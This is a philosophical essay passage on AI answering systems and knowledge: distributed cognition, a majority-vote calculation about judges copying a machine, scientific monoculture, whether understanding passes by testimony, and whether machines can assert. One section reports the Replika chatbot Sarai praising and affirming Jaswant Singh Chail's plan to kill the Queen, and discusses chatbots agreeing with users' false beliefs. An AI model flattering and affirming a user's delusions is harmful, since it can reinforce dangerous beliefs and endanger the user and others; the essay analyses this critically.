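Giere, however, attributes knowledge only to people. He argues in *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* that one can appreciate distributed cognitive systems while restricting agency to their human parts. Vaesen recounts one of Giere's examples in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*. A woman with a desktop computer can quickly multiply two ten-digit numbers, which she could hardly do alone, but it would be odd to say that she and the computer, as a single system, remembered the answer or regretted forgetting it.

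Vaesen thinks this position is unstable. If only people can know, then the Hubble Space Telescope and its computers merely produce data, and knowledge arises when a scientist accepts what the pictures show. That leaves one system that supplies evidence and another that knows, which is the traditional view Giere wanted to replace. The objection seems too quick, because knowledge could arise only at the last step and still be produced by the whole system. But Vaesen is right that Giere owes an account of what is special about that step. In *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, Giere responds by rejecting the principle that people and artefacts are equivalent parts, and defends a view of scientific cognition that puts people at the centre without confining it to them. *Cognición distribuida* defends Giere against some of his critics but leaves open whether a distributed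 system could have mental properties of its own, and presents two recent attempts to say when it reasonably could.

Answering systems make this dispute practical. Suppose one of them compares thousands of old case reports, finds a dangerous combination of drugs that no person has noticed, and files the result where pharmacists' software can use it. On Bird's account, medicine as a field may now know about the danger, if the checks on the system are good enough. On Giere's account, nobody knows until a person accepts the result. Giere's account is closer to how people speak, and it keeps a person in the system whom others can ask for reasons. But Bird's account better explains why a hospital that ignored the warning could not excuse itself by saying that nobody knew.

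### Machines as members of the network

The best argument for admitting answering systems to such a network is that it already contains many things that aren't human. People accept the alidade because it gives accurate bearings, even though it can't understand what a lighthouse is. Marchal and colleagues similarly hold that a system need not understand the truth so long as it reliably tracks it. An answering system can also do things no earlier instrument could, such as explaining a doctor's jargon to a patient and suggesting what to ask next, or helping to write down oral traditions that archives have missed. Professor O. had to think of searching in Dr N.'s field, whereas a system with access to all the journals might have brought up Dr N.'s discovery unprompted.

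Marchal and colleagues set conditions for membership, starting with competence. They want thresholds agreed for each subject before a system is widely used. A competent system can distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and can recognise a scientific consensus despite loud fringe dissent. It also keeps its information consistent over time, so that when it updates who the pope is, it also revises what it says about the Catholic Church's views on certain issues.

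Their next condition is falsifiability, meaning that others must be able to show that the system is wrong. When asked, it should state what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and what would overturn its conclusion. Current models do this badly, because the reasoning they write out may be plausible without reflecting how they reached the answer. Marchal and colleagues also ask for epistemically virtuous behaviour, such as avoiding falsehoods, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising beliefs in light of evidence.

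The remaining conditions concern the machine's surroundings. Cryptographically signed provenance records would show where a claim came from and which systems had handled it, though they could also help with surveillance. "Knowledge sanctuaries" would be collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked and that libraries, universities and heritage organisations protect as a reference. Marchal and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that finds a fictional story on social media about a company's collapse and reports it as news. Other systems repeat the report, and soon anyone who looks for confirmation finds plenty. A provenance record would show that all these reports came from one invented story.

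These conditions are demanding, and even a system that met them would lack the shared experience of the navy's teams. A plotter can diagnose a sailor's mistake because he used to take bearings himself, but no user of an answering system has ever done its job. An audit trail has to make up for this missing experience. It may not do so very well, since people sometimes trust a system more simply because it gives an explanation, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge.

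So far the machine has joined a network of people. Smart (2017), in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, instead puts a machine at the centre, the possibility that came up with Digital Andy. He calls this human-extended machine cognition, because people do some of the processing by which the machine thinks. He doesn't include every machine that benefits from people. Amazon and Netflix base recommendations on their customers' choices, and Google's PageRank algorithm uses the links that people put on web pages, but he thinks these people only shape the material that the machine works on, rather than doing any of the processing. He is convinced that human-extended machine cognition is possible because existing projects already pass tasks to large numbers of people online.

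The idea might apply to a pharmacist whose software decides on every prescription and needs her only to read out labels it cannot scan. Her role would be roughly that of the sailor at the alidade who works with the plotter, and she could easily become someone who only reports readings. Distributed cognition gives no reason to call this arrangement bad, since the pharmacist and the software together may be more accurate than she ever was alone. Giere could object that the pharmacist, the only part of the system that can know anything, has the least to do.

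### Eleven judges and one machine

A network of good members can still perform badly if they all rely on the same source. Suppose eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question and the group adopts the majority's answer. Each judge is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. There are 462 ways to choose which six judges are right, each with a probability of 0.7⁶ × 0.3⁵, so the chance that exactly six are right is 13.2%. Adding the chances for seven through eleven gives a 92.2% chance that the majority is right. This is an instance of a theorem, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, that larger groups do better as long as their members are independent and more often right than wrong.

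If all eleven judges instead repeat the answer of a machine that is right 90% of the time, each judge's accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, but the group's accuracy falls to 90%, because eleven copies of an answer are no more reliable than one. Every judge has a good reason to switch, and none of them will notice the group's loss in her own results.

When judges copy the machine, the group's errors also become harder to spot. Independent judges are all wrong on about one question in 560,000, so when the majority is wrong, someone has almost always dissented. A split vote is therefore a sign of possible error, like the navigators' wide triangle. Judges who copy the machine always agree, so their votes give no such sign on the one question in ten that they get wrong.

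If only some of the judges consult the machine, and its errors are independent of theirs, the results are as follows.

| Judges who decide for themselves | Judges who repeat the machine | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 92.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 94.2% |
| 9 | 2 | 95.0% |
| 8 | 3 | 94.5% |
| 7 | 4 | 93.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 91.1% |
| 5 or fewer | 6 or more | 90.0% |

Five independent judges make no difference, because the six who copy the machine outvote them. The group does best with nine independent judges and two copiers, so it gains from having the machine's answer but not from having many copies of it. It does even better if all eleven judge for themselves and the machine's answer counts as two extra votes, in which case the group is right 96.0% of the time. The judges still help when the machine is stronger. A machine that is right 95% of the time beats the eleven on their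 own, but if they keep voting and its answer counts as four votes, the group is right 97.4% of the time.

Real groups rarely meet these assumptions. The calculation treats all questions as equally hard and all judges as equally good. Experts who learned from the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes, so 92.2% is too high for most human groups. A machine that learned from those textbooks will share some of the mistakes and would add less than the table suggests. The calculation also assumes that the judges never talk to one another. Discussion can help by revealing evidence that only one person has, but it can also spread an error, and Hutchins found in computer simulations of groups that more communication is not always better.

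The calculation also applies only where a group pools its answers. Eleven pharmacists who serve different customers don't vote on their answers, and their customers are better off if each pharmacist is right 90% of the time. Shared error still matters to them, because if the system is wrong about a pair of drugs, it may well be wrong in all eleven shops on the same day, and none of the pharmacists is likely to hear from a colleague who got it right.

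An organisation can keep judges independent by having them commit to an answer before they see the machine's, or by maintaining a separate source. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on a mariners' forum, someone who saw navy teams at work between 1972 and 1987 recalls that a second team plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup. This requires a second team, which an organisation that bought an answering system to save labour may not want to pay for.

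### Shared methods in science

Scientists who take advice from the same system may come to share methods and questions as well as answers. Philip Kitcher explained in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) why this can be harmful even when the advice is good. In a simplified version of his example, ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. One method has a 60% chance of success and another has 30%, and five chemists are enough to give either method its full chance. The group's chance of success is 60% if everyone picks the likelier method, but 72% if they divide evenly and the methods succeed or fail independently.

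Kitcher adds that impure motives can help here. A chemist who wants credit for the discovery may choose the less popular method because she will have fewer rivals. But if all ten chemists ask an answering system which method is more likely to work, it may give each the same correct answer and so undo the division of labour.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett raise a similar concern about science as a whole. They warn of scientific monocultures, in which the questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the rest, and the standpoint built into AI tools displaces the varied standpoints of scientists. Researchers might then believe they were exploring every testable hypothesis when they were exploring only those AI can help to test. Marchal and colleagues repeat the warning, and point to systems that learn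 from overlapping data and pursue similar objectives. Asking a rival company's system may therefore not provide an independent opinion.

Messeri and Crockett made an argument but didn't measure the effect. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for it in 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI use was associated with a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. This fits the warning but doesn't prove it, because the study's definition of AI includes methods much older than chatbots, and AI may attract people to topics that already have plenty of data.

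More hopefully, Marchal and colleagues suggest that an AI system could act as devil's advocate when a team agrees too readily, or draw attention to the views of a minority. A system that advised all ten chemists could even divide them between the methods better than they would divide themselves, because it could count how many it had sent to each. But it would then have to recommend the less promising method to five of them, and the chemists might reasonably ask whether it was advising them or managing them.

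### Errors that people and chatbots build together

If knowledge can belong to a whole network, error can too. Lucy Osler, in *Hallucinating with AI*, describes two ways in which a person and a chatbot can arrive at a false belief together. In one, the chatbot supplies the mistake. She imagines an Otto who uses a chatbot in place of his notebook. When he asks for his favourite places in New York, the chatbot includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which doesn't exist, and he wanders round Manhattan looking for it. In Osler's view, Otto does his remembering with the chatbot, so the error distorts the remembering itself rather than merely giving him false information. A generated photograph of him at the museum might even leave him with a memory of having been there.

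In the other, the chatbot builds on the person's own mistake. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, a companion chatbot on the app Replika, and had told it that he was an assassin. Sarai replied that it was impressed, called the plan wise and assured him that he was well trained. An assessment after his arrest found that he had psychosis. Osler notes that people with delusions often don't act on them, and speculates that Sarai's agreement made Chail's delusions feel like a reality he shared with someone. A single case can't establish this, since nobody can say what he would have done without the chatbot.

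The calculation with the judges helps explain why such agreement is worth so little. People check their sense of reality against one another, as Osler does when she hears a ringing noise and asks her partner whether he hears it too. His answer helps her because he can hear for himself. A chatbot usually starts from whatever the user has told it. When a user asks how to recover a fortune that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, it assumes the fortune exists and suggests talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer. The user may feel that two parties now agree, although the chatbot has only repeated her own claim.

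Companies can make their systems less flattering and more willing to challenge people. Osler doubts this will be enough, because a system cannot check most of what people tell it about their own lives. Provenance records and knowledge sanctuaries would not help much either, since no library holds the facts about one family's money. The user would have to ask her brother, who might know whether there was ever a fortune.

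## The view that nobody can understand on another's behalf

On Bird's account, a scientific field can know something that none of its living members has in mind, because it remains available in journals to anyone who needs it. Many philosophers who could accept this about knowledge would not accept it about understanding. They think a pharmacist can learn that two drugs are dangerous together by asking someone who knows, but can't come to understand why in the same way. Hazlett calls this position testimonial understanding pessimism and its opponents optimists. He describes pessimism as the traditional view, which is a little surprising, since philosophers who study testimony have mostly given up the ideal of the self-sufficient knower, while pessimists have kept it for understanding.

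Pessimists accept that teachers are useful. *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?* (Tanigawa, 2025) quotes Linda Zagzebski, who allows that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding, in the hope that the student will acquire it. She claims that telling someone a fact can give them knowledge directly, whereas an explanation at best helps them reach understanding themselves.

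The example of the house fire and the faulty wiring comes from Pritchard, who is also a pessimist. In his version, his young son hears about the wiring, and Pritchard says the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why.

### What the pharmacist would have to be able to do

Philosophers often distinguish understanding why something happened, such as why Saigon fell, from understanding a whole subject, such as the Vietnam War. Hazlett suspects that the difference is mostly one of wording. It is hard to imagine someone who understands the Comanche dominance of the Great Plains but has no idea why it happened. Both kinds of understanding plausibly require grasping how things depend on one another. The difference in size still matters to someone who uses an answering system, because a single reply can explain why two drugs are dangerous together but could not make its reader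 understand pharmacology.

Alison Hills gives a detailed account of the first kind in *Understanding Why* (2016). She holds that someone who understands why something is so has a kind of intellectual control over the reason, and that this control involves six abilities. In the pharmacist's case, the reason is that one drug blocks the liver enzyme that clears the other.

| Ability | What the pharmacist could do if she had it |
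|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow a colleague who tells her about the enzyme |
| Explain the matter in her own words | Tell the patient why he can't have the new drug, without reading from the screen |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Work out from the blocked enzyme that the other drug will build up |
| Give the reason for the conclusion | Name the blocked enzyme when she hears that the drug has built up |
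| Draw the right conclusion in a similar case | Work out that a medicine which speeds up the enzyme would clear the drug too soon |
| Give the right reason in a similar case | Suggest this cause when the drug stops working in a patient who takes such a medicine |

The one-word "no" gives her none of these abilities. Her training has probably given her most of them in a general form, and she lacks only the fact that these two drugs interact this way. The patient may lack the general abilities too, so he could understand much less from the same explanation. He could memorise the sentence about the enzyme perfectly and still not know how to answer a question about a medicine that speeds the enzyme up.

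### Whether understanding is an achievement

Pritchard argues that understanding is an achievement, by which he means a success that someone owes to her own ability and that requires her either to overcome a significant obstacle or to use significant ability. Nobody achieves anything in this sense merely by accepting what she hears. If both claims are true, nobody can come to understand something merely by accepting what she hears.

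Optimists have attacked both claims. Kenneth Boyd points out that understanding can be easy. In Hazlett's example, someone comes home to find a pillow in tatters and the dog nibbling on a scrap of it. She understands at once what happened to the pillow, without overcoming any obstacle. According to Boyd, this is because people who already know a subject can fit new information into connections they grasped earlier. This is true of the pharmacist, who hardly needs to think to see why the combination is dangerous once she reads that one drug blocks the enzyme.

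Knowledge from testimony can also be hard to get, because the hearer has to grasp the claim, interpret the speaker and judge whether to believe him. Federica Malfatti's example is the statement that we cannot observe a superposition because of decoherence. Most people would struggle even to believe this, since they don't know what it means. She suspects that the achievement argument looks convincing because its defenders compare easy cases of knowledge with hard cases of understanding. Hazlett adds that nobody can believe something on another person's behalf either. Each person must do her own knowing as well as her own understanding.

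These replies defeat the argument in its general form. Pritchard could still say that understanding a hard subject is an achievement for anyone, but so is knowing a fact that is hard to learn.

### Feelings, pictures and practice

Another argument for pessimism is that understanding requires a feeling of things making sense, and nobody can pass on a feeling by testimony, so nobody can pass on understanding that way either. Hazlett replies that this doesn't follow, because people gain knowledge from statements even though knowledge requires concepts, which a speaker can't pass on just by making a statement. He also doubts that understanding requires the feeling. When a driver whose old car lurches and strains suddenly realises that the parking brake is on, she has the feeling because she has understood, so it is a result of understanding rather than a part of it. The feeling would also be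 a poor guide to whether someone reading a fluent explanation on a screen has understood, since a false explanation can produce it too.

Zagzebski argues that understanding involves seeing how parts relate, which people often represent with maps, graphs or models, whereas testimony passes on statements. Hazlett replies that plenty of ordinary knowledge doesn't fit into sentences. He knows what a house wren looks like, but couldn't describe one well enough to distinguish it from similar birds. Plato raised a related worry that juries can reach a true verdict from hearsay without having what an eyewitness has. But people understand how microphysical processes work without having witnessed any, so understanding can't always require first-hand acquaintance.

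Hazlett also thinks that pessimists oversimplify testimony as a speaker stating a fact and a hearer believing it. People also show one another things and explain them, often with comparisons and questions. Alfred Hitchcock reportedly explained suspense by comparing two bombs under a table. One goes off, which merely surprises the audience, and the other doesn't, which creates suspense.

A pessimist could object that explaining isn't testimony, because a listener who follows an explanation no longer depends on the speaker. Hazlett argues that the listener often still does. She accepts the explanation partly because she finds the speaker credible, she can refer challengers to him, and she can blame him if it is wrong. Even a pharmacist who can reason perfectly about enzymes relies on others for the claim that a drug blocks a particular enzyme, and if that claim is wrong, she will reason from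 it just as fluently.

Hills's list suggests a different argument, that understanding consists of abilities and that abilities come from practice, not from being told. Hazlett denies that understanding consists of abilities. Someone can predict what a climate policy would do because she understands why the climate is changing, so the ability results from the understanding. He also gives an example of an ability that takes no practice. The chef Jacques Pépin explains how to test meat by comparing it with the muscle below one's thumb, which feels like rare meat when the thumb touches the index finger and gets firmer as one adds the other fingers. Anyone who hears this can use the test straight away. The explanation works, though, because it adds one comparison to the listener's existing ability to tell how firm something feels, much as the sentence about the enzyme adds one fact to the pharmacist's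 training.

Much of this dispute depends on what counts as passing something on. Stephen Grimm, for instance, calls understanding an ability and still sides with the optimists. Malfatti distinguishes a strict sense of passing something on from a liberal one. In the strict sense, the hearer depends entirely on the speaker, who deserves all the credit. In the liberal sense, testimony only has to play a robust and prominent part in the hearer's success. Even knowledge rarely passes between people in the strict sense, and she sees no reason to deny that understanding can pass in the liberal one.

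Tanigawa accepts this but still defends pessimism as a claim about how understanding compares with knowledge. When the boy sensibly accepts what his father says about the wiring, he inherits the reliable link to the truth that makes his father's belief knowledge, but not his father's view of why the belief makes sense, because whether he can see that depends on what he already knows and can work out. Tanigawa thinks understanding requires such a view and knowledge doesn't. This is the best version of pessimism, since it allows that some understanding is easy to gain and some knowledge is hard to gain. But the boy gains knowledge only if he grasps the sentence. An optimist could similarly say that an explanation succeeds only if the listener follows it, and that he then gains understanding. The remaining difference may be one of degree, in that a listener usually has to do more to follow an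 explanation than to grasp a bare fact.

Paulina Sliwa would go further, since she holds that understanding is simply a matter of knowing. On her view, the boy needs more knowledge, perhaps that a damaged wire can get hot enough to set fire to the wood around it. His father could tell him that too. That seems right, but the boy would still have to put the two facts together.

### A source that doesn't understand

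If a listener does part of the work of understanding an explanation, perhaps its source needn't understand it at all. Matteo Baggio's *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* examines a principle that rules this out: if someone comes to understand a phenomenon solely on the basis of another's testimony, the other must understand it too. Philosophers call this a counter-closure principle. Closure principles are about how knowledge extends from what someone already knows to what she infers from it, while counter-closure principles are about what its source must have been like. Counter-closure principles are based on the idea that nobody can pass on knowledge or understanding she doesn't have.

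Baggio points out that the matching principle for inference already faces a counterexample from Ted Warfield. A man looks at his watch, concludes that it is exactly 2:58 p.m. and infers that he isn't late for his seven o'clock meeting. The time is actually 2:57, so his premise is false and therefore not knowledge, but he surely knows that he isn't late.

Baggio compares three sources of testimony. Jennifer Lackey's Stella is a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because it is her job. Lilith, from Malfatti's *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019), denies that people are changing the climate but carefully explains to her pupils how greenhouse gases warm the planet. HealthBot-X is an imaginary medical AI system. A patient called Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and bouts of paralysis for over five years that no expert can explain. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and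 history, and the system suggests a rare disorder called stiff-person syndrome and an antibody test to confirm it. Tom's doctors accept its reasoning, and the diagnosis turns out to be correct. Baggio argues that the three cases have the same structure, so anyone who thinks Lilith's pupils can gain understanding from her should also think the doctors can gain it from HealthBot-X.

Lilith is a weaker example than she looks. Baggio says that Lilith understands the theory of climate change but not climate change itself, because she hasn't made the theory part of her own view of the world. But she can explain the theory and work out what follows from it, which covers most of what Hills asks for. Her case shows that a teacher needn't believe what she teaches, but not that she can teach it without grasping it.

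HealthBot-X is a better example, because Baggio assumes that it has no beliefs or understanding. One could object that the doctors' understanding comes from the antibody test, but Baggio replies that they would probably never have ordered the test without the system, and that they gained some basic understanding from its output before the results came back. However, they could understand the output only because they had studied medicine. Tom's partner might have learned little more than the name of a disease from the same diagnosis.

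This makes the word "solely" in the principle important. If it excludes everything the listener already knew, hardly anyone gains understanding solely from testimony, and the principle is hard to refute but useless. If it allows for background knowledge, the principle is probably false, even without considering AI. Tanigawa mentions a detective who comes to understand a crime from several witnesses, none of whom understands it. An answering system could similarly supply information to someone who can put it together. Stuart's *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* defends a compatible view of science, that no current or near-future algorithm has the skills that make up one kind of understanding, but that scientists can use algorithms to improve their own. Baggio also has to show that a system's output counts as testimony, which other philosophers deny.

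### Bare answers and tutors

Whether a person gains understanding from an answering system depends largely on what they ask it for. In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) assumes that understanding depends both on having a correct explanation and on how well that explanation fits with everything else the person thinks. She notes that if a correct explanation were enough, any sufficiently accurate system would provide understanding. Because fit matters too, a good teacher needs what she calls epistemic empathy, the ability to see how things look from the student's position.

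In her example, a student on a school trip sees wild flamingos at Lake Constance and supposes they have escaped from a zoo. The teacher realises that the student thinks the lake is too cold for flamingos. She says there is no zoo nearby, points out that they are both in shirts in mid-November, and reminds the student of the green parrots they saw in the school courtyard. She then suggests that a warming climate has brought the flamingos north. The student already knew most of the relevant facts, and the teacher knew which ones to connect.

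Malfatti tried something similar on ChatGPT 4.0. She wrote that she had seen wild flamingos at the lake and added only "Weird, right?" The system inferred that she wanted an explanation and offered three: the birds had strayed while migrating, escaped from captivity, or been set free. She was impressed, and said she would call a person who replied like this empathetic. This was an informal test of an old model, and the system didn't ask what she already believed, as a tutor might. When she asked how to explain the flamingos to a four-year-old, it suggested saying that they were like travellers, and maybe wanted to see the beautiful lake and say hello. Malfatti counts this as adapting to the child's level. But a child who accepted it would expect flamingos at any pretty lake, so on Hills's test the child would have gained very little.

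A good teacher sometimes has to refuse what a student wants. Malfatti describes a student who memorises isolated facts because he only cares about winning the pub quiz. She thinks a caring teacher would try to change his aims, perhaps by setting an exam that he can't pass without understanding the subject. A tutoring system could do the same by withholding an answer until the student has attempted one. The pharmacist with a patient at the counter would rightly find being made to wait like this maddening. She needs the "no" first, then the reason, and later, if she has time, a question about what would change if the patient stopped taking his old medicine.

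### Hila on the incentive to comprehend

Even if answering systems can help people understand, people may not bother to use them that way. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable answers take away the incentive to understand. He distinguishes two ways in which a belief can be justified. It can come from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as good eyesight or a trustworthy textbook, or the believer can have access to the reasons that support it, which Hila calls reflective knowledge. For example, a commuter crosses a bridge on trust, while an engineer with reflective knowledge can explain the reasons for its design standards and when to change them.

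Hila accepts that people must take most things on trust. In return, he thinks each person has a duty to apply the highest standards in her own field and to keep checking the reliability of her sources elsewhere. Knowledge grows because enough people in each field still examine the reasons for its claims. Language models, in his view, can pass on the results of this work but have no access to the reasons. People who rely on the models stop learning the reasons too, and errors spread because fewer people can catch them. Eventually the models have less well-reasoned material to draw on.

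Hila argues carefully for some of these steps. He bases his claim that language models lack reflective knowledge on an account of what such knowledge requires, though other philosophers dispute whether machines can understand. His definitions also imply that someone who accepts an answer without its reasons has less reflective knowledge than someone who has worked through those reasons.

Hila's claim that better models will leave people less reason to think is an empirical guess. He infers it from the linguist George Zipf's principle of least effort, on which people take the easiest route to what they want, but he offers no measurements of how much people comprehend before and after they start using such systems. The principle could also support the opposite conclusion, because an answering system makes it easier to get not only a bare answer but also an explanation that might once have taken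 an afternoon in a library to find. Which effect is larger depends on how much people already wanted to understand.

This step also doesn't depend on the machine's lack of reasons. If the pharmacist could phone a brilliant pharmacologist all day, she would be just as tempted to ask instead of thinking. But the pharmacologist would still understand, whereas if every specialist relied on the machine in the same way, there might be nobody left who did. Hila himself says the decline could stop, because people would have a new incentive to reason for themselves if outsourcing made the stock of reliable knowledge stagnate. But this correction might come late, since it takes years to train a specialist.

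Hila proposes remedies at three levels. Individuals should learn what language models can and can't do, and resist the instant answer when they have something to learn. Institutions should set norms for good use, and public libraries should play a large part in this. Organisations and legislators should consider firm rules, which might forbid harmful uses or require models to steer people towards understanding. The advice to individuals looks weakest on his own assumptions, because people who always take the easiest route won't resist an instant answer for long. Hila knows this and hopes social norms will make up for weak self-control. Rules could do more, but they would need to distinguish a student who should work out an answer from a pharmacist who needs one now. A pharmacy chain could probably manage this better than a legislature. For example, it could let staff act on a warning at once,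 then ask them on Friday to explain a few of the week's warnings in their own words.

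## The view that a machine cannot answer for what it says

Baggio's argument about HealthBot-X assumed that a machine's output can be testimony. Many philosophers reject this because they think that testimony involves giving one's word and that an answering system cannot do so. Their objection is not that machines are unreliable.

### Giving one's word

This view draws on the assurance account of testimony, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Richard Moran. On this account, a speaker who tells someone something offers to take responsibility for its truth, as well as giving evidence of what she thinks. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) gives the example of Sam, who asks Penny whether the clinic is open. When she says it is, she takes responsibility for that claim. Sam may ask how she knows, and he can complain to her if he finds the clinic shut. If his wife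 doubts that it is open, he can refer her to Penny instead of defending the claim himself.

Suppose Sam had instead sneaked a look at Penny's diary and read that the clinic was open. His evidence would be about as good, perhaps better, since people seldom lie in their diaries. But he could hardly complain to Penny if the entry was wrong, because she hadn't told him anything.

A speaker's assurance about the clinic's hours is worth very little if she has no idea what they are, however sincere she is. So the account must also require some competence. The dispute is about whether a competent speaker's offer to stand behind her words adds anything beyond her reliability.

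### Why a commitment needs someone to hold it

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) makes the fullest argument against machine testimony. It starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and accepting what follows from it. Someone who claims that an object is wholly copper has to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. The commitment extends to actions. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old who walks confidently into a room and says that the house is on fire can't really mean it, because he isn't about to grab his favourite toy and run.

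Sparrow and Flenady add that only someone others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment, and that most writers on AI ethics agree that machines can't be morally responsible. It follows that machines can't assert anything. Their output is like the squawk of a parrot that has learned to say "That is red" in front of red things. A listener can infer from a reliable parrot that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor, but she has to answer for that inference herself.

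They think machines can't be responsible because responsibility requires a being who could feel remorse and suffer punishment, and people recognise such feelings through faces and bodies. It is hard to say what it would mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but their argument needs only the conclusion that machines can't be responsible, which a reader can accept for other reasons.

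Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, give an argument for this view that doesn't depend on remorse. They hold that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world, and only if the agents it deals with can sanction it. A language model with only its initial training on text doesn't meet the first requirement, but it may do so after developers train it further to give replies that are correct or keep to a given source. They think it still fails the second, because assertion is a social practice with rules and nobody can penalise the model for breaking them.

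Mahrad Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from cooperation instead. A cooperative speaker respects her listener by trying to get things right for him, and he owes her respect in return. It would be rude of the pharmacist to walk off while a pharmacologist was answering her question, but not to close a chatbot's window mid-answer. Almotahari concludes that a system to which nobody owes this respect can't have been cooperating, and so can't have given its word. This won't persuade anyone who suspects that people owe AI systems some consideration.

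Elizabeth Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, calls the output of such systems fake testimony, which achieves what its creators intend by mimicking an act of communication. She treats whether it also spreads information differently as a separate question. In earlier work she discussed a traveller who hears departure times over an airport loudspeaker and then learns that the voice is automated. Fricker thinks the traveller still has the same reason to believe the announcement, because what matters is that it relays something known. This works well for departure times, which the airline's staff know, but less well if an answering system infers that two drugs are dangerous together and no person has ever recorded this, since nobody has that knowledge for it to relay.

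*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* says that either chatbots don't speak at all, or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a more radical claim in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. If they are right, the "no" on the pharmacist's screen states nothing, so it isn't even a false or unsupported statement.

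Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that speakers' intentions settle what words mean on a given occasion. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge what she said to be false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the same holds for words in general. Sounds and marks have no meaning of their own, and a speaker's intention helps determine which convention applies to them. "There is something in the boot" is about a car if the speaker is using British English and about footwear if she is using Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model has the intentions needed to settle such questions.

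One reply is that a model can defer to the people who use the language, much as someone can talk about Aristotle without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond with another story about Sita. She overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat is meant. What she reports depends on what the other speaker meant, so deference still relies on somebody's intention. It is also hard to say whose intention a model could defer to, since it was trained on countless texts about both kinds of bat.

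Another reply is that words get their meaning from their connections with one another, so a model might only need to link "bat" to "wing" and "cave" in the right way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this too, and their general point that any set of signs has endless possible interpretations counts against it.

Their conclusion is less drastic than it sounds, because they accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from these outputs. They also say that a model's use of "tall", whose meaning depends on whom one is comparing, is indeterminate so long as the output doesn't take its meaning from the user's prompt. This concession matters a good deal for answering systems, because replies nearly always do take their meaning from the prompt. The pharmacist named two drugs and meant her question in a definite way, and it seems natural for "no" to take its meaning from that question.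 The argument looks stronger for text that a model produces with hardly any prompt.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the other side in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which is, according to its subtitle, a philosophical defence of AI cognition. Marchal and colleagues cite it, apparently by mistake, among works that doubt machines have justified beliefs or intentions in the way people do. In a master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) more plausibly counts the two among philosophers who are optimistic about mental states in present-day AI. If Cappelen and Dever are right, the argument that the outputs are meaningless fails. The commitment argument could survive, though, because a speaker can have beliefs and intentions and still be unable to answer for what he says, as a two-year-old is.

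### What a thermometer promises

Reliabilists think that a reliable process is enough to justify a belief. They can grant that machines make no commitments and ask why that should matter. Freiman and Miller's Sam also takes his daughter's temperature, and the thermometer shows 38.2°C. Its makers may have vouched for its general reliability, but they haven't vouched for this reading. Sam surely still knows that she has a fever. The philosopher Ernest Sosa even regards testimony as a kind of instrument, which people use successfully because it is reliable, usually without knowing how it works.

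The example shows that a person can gain knowledge without anyone's assurance of the particular claim. So the commitment argument shows at most that people learn from answering systems as they learn from instruments, not that they learn nothing from them. Sparrow and Flenady write that machine "assertions" in themselves give no reason for belief, but they allow that someone can watch a machine over time and come to rely on it. In their terms, that person has vouched for it herself.

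Freiman and Miller complain that Sosa presents an instrument's reliability as a brute fact, when people have to produce and maintain it. Early thermometers containing different liquids, such as water and mercury, agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but showed different temperatures in the same lukewarm bath, so scientists had to adjust them until they agreed better. Standard time still comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks because none is perfectly steady, and people recalibrate those that drift too far. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg once argued that trust in a thermometer is only as good as the user's own grounds for it. He later accepted that the norms thermometer makers follow also give users legitimate expectations.

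The makers of an answering system have a harder job than the makers of a thermometer. A thermometer measures one quantity, and a second thermometer can check it. An answering system covers many subjects, and may be excellent on tax law but poor on drugs. The pharmacist can therefore learn little from its overall record about how reliable it is on drug combinations, which is what she needs to know.

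### Testimony of a new kind

Freiman and Miller take a middle position. They call a machine's linguistic output quasi-testimony if its makers designed it to resemble human testimony closely enough and it conforms to norms like those for human testimony. A computer's airport announcement qualifies because it informs travellers in the same way as an employee reading out the same words. A heart monitor's trace doesn't qualify because it isn't in words.

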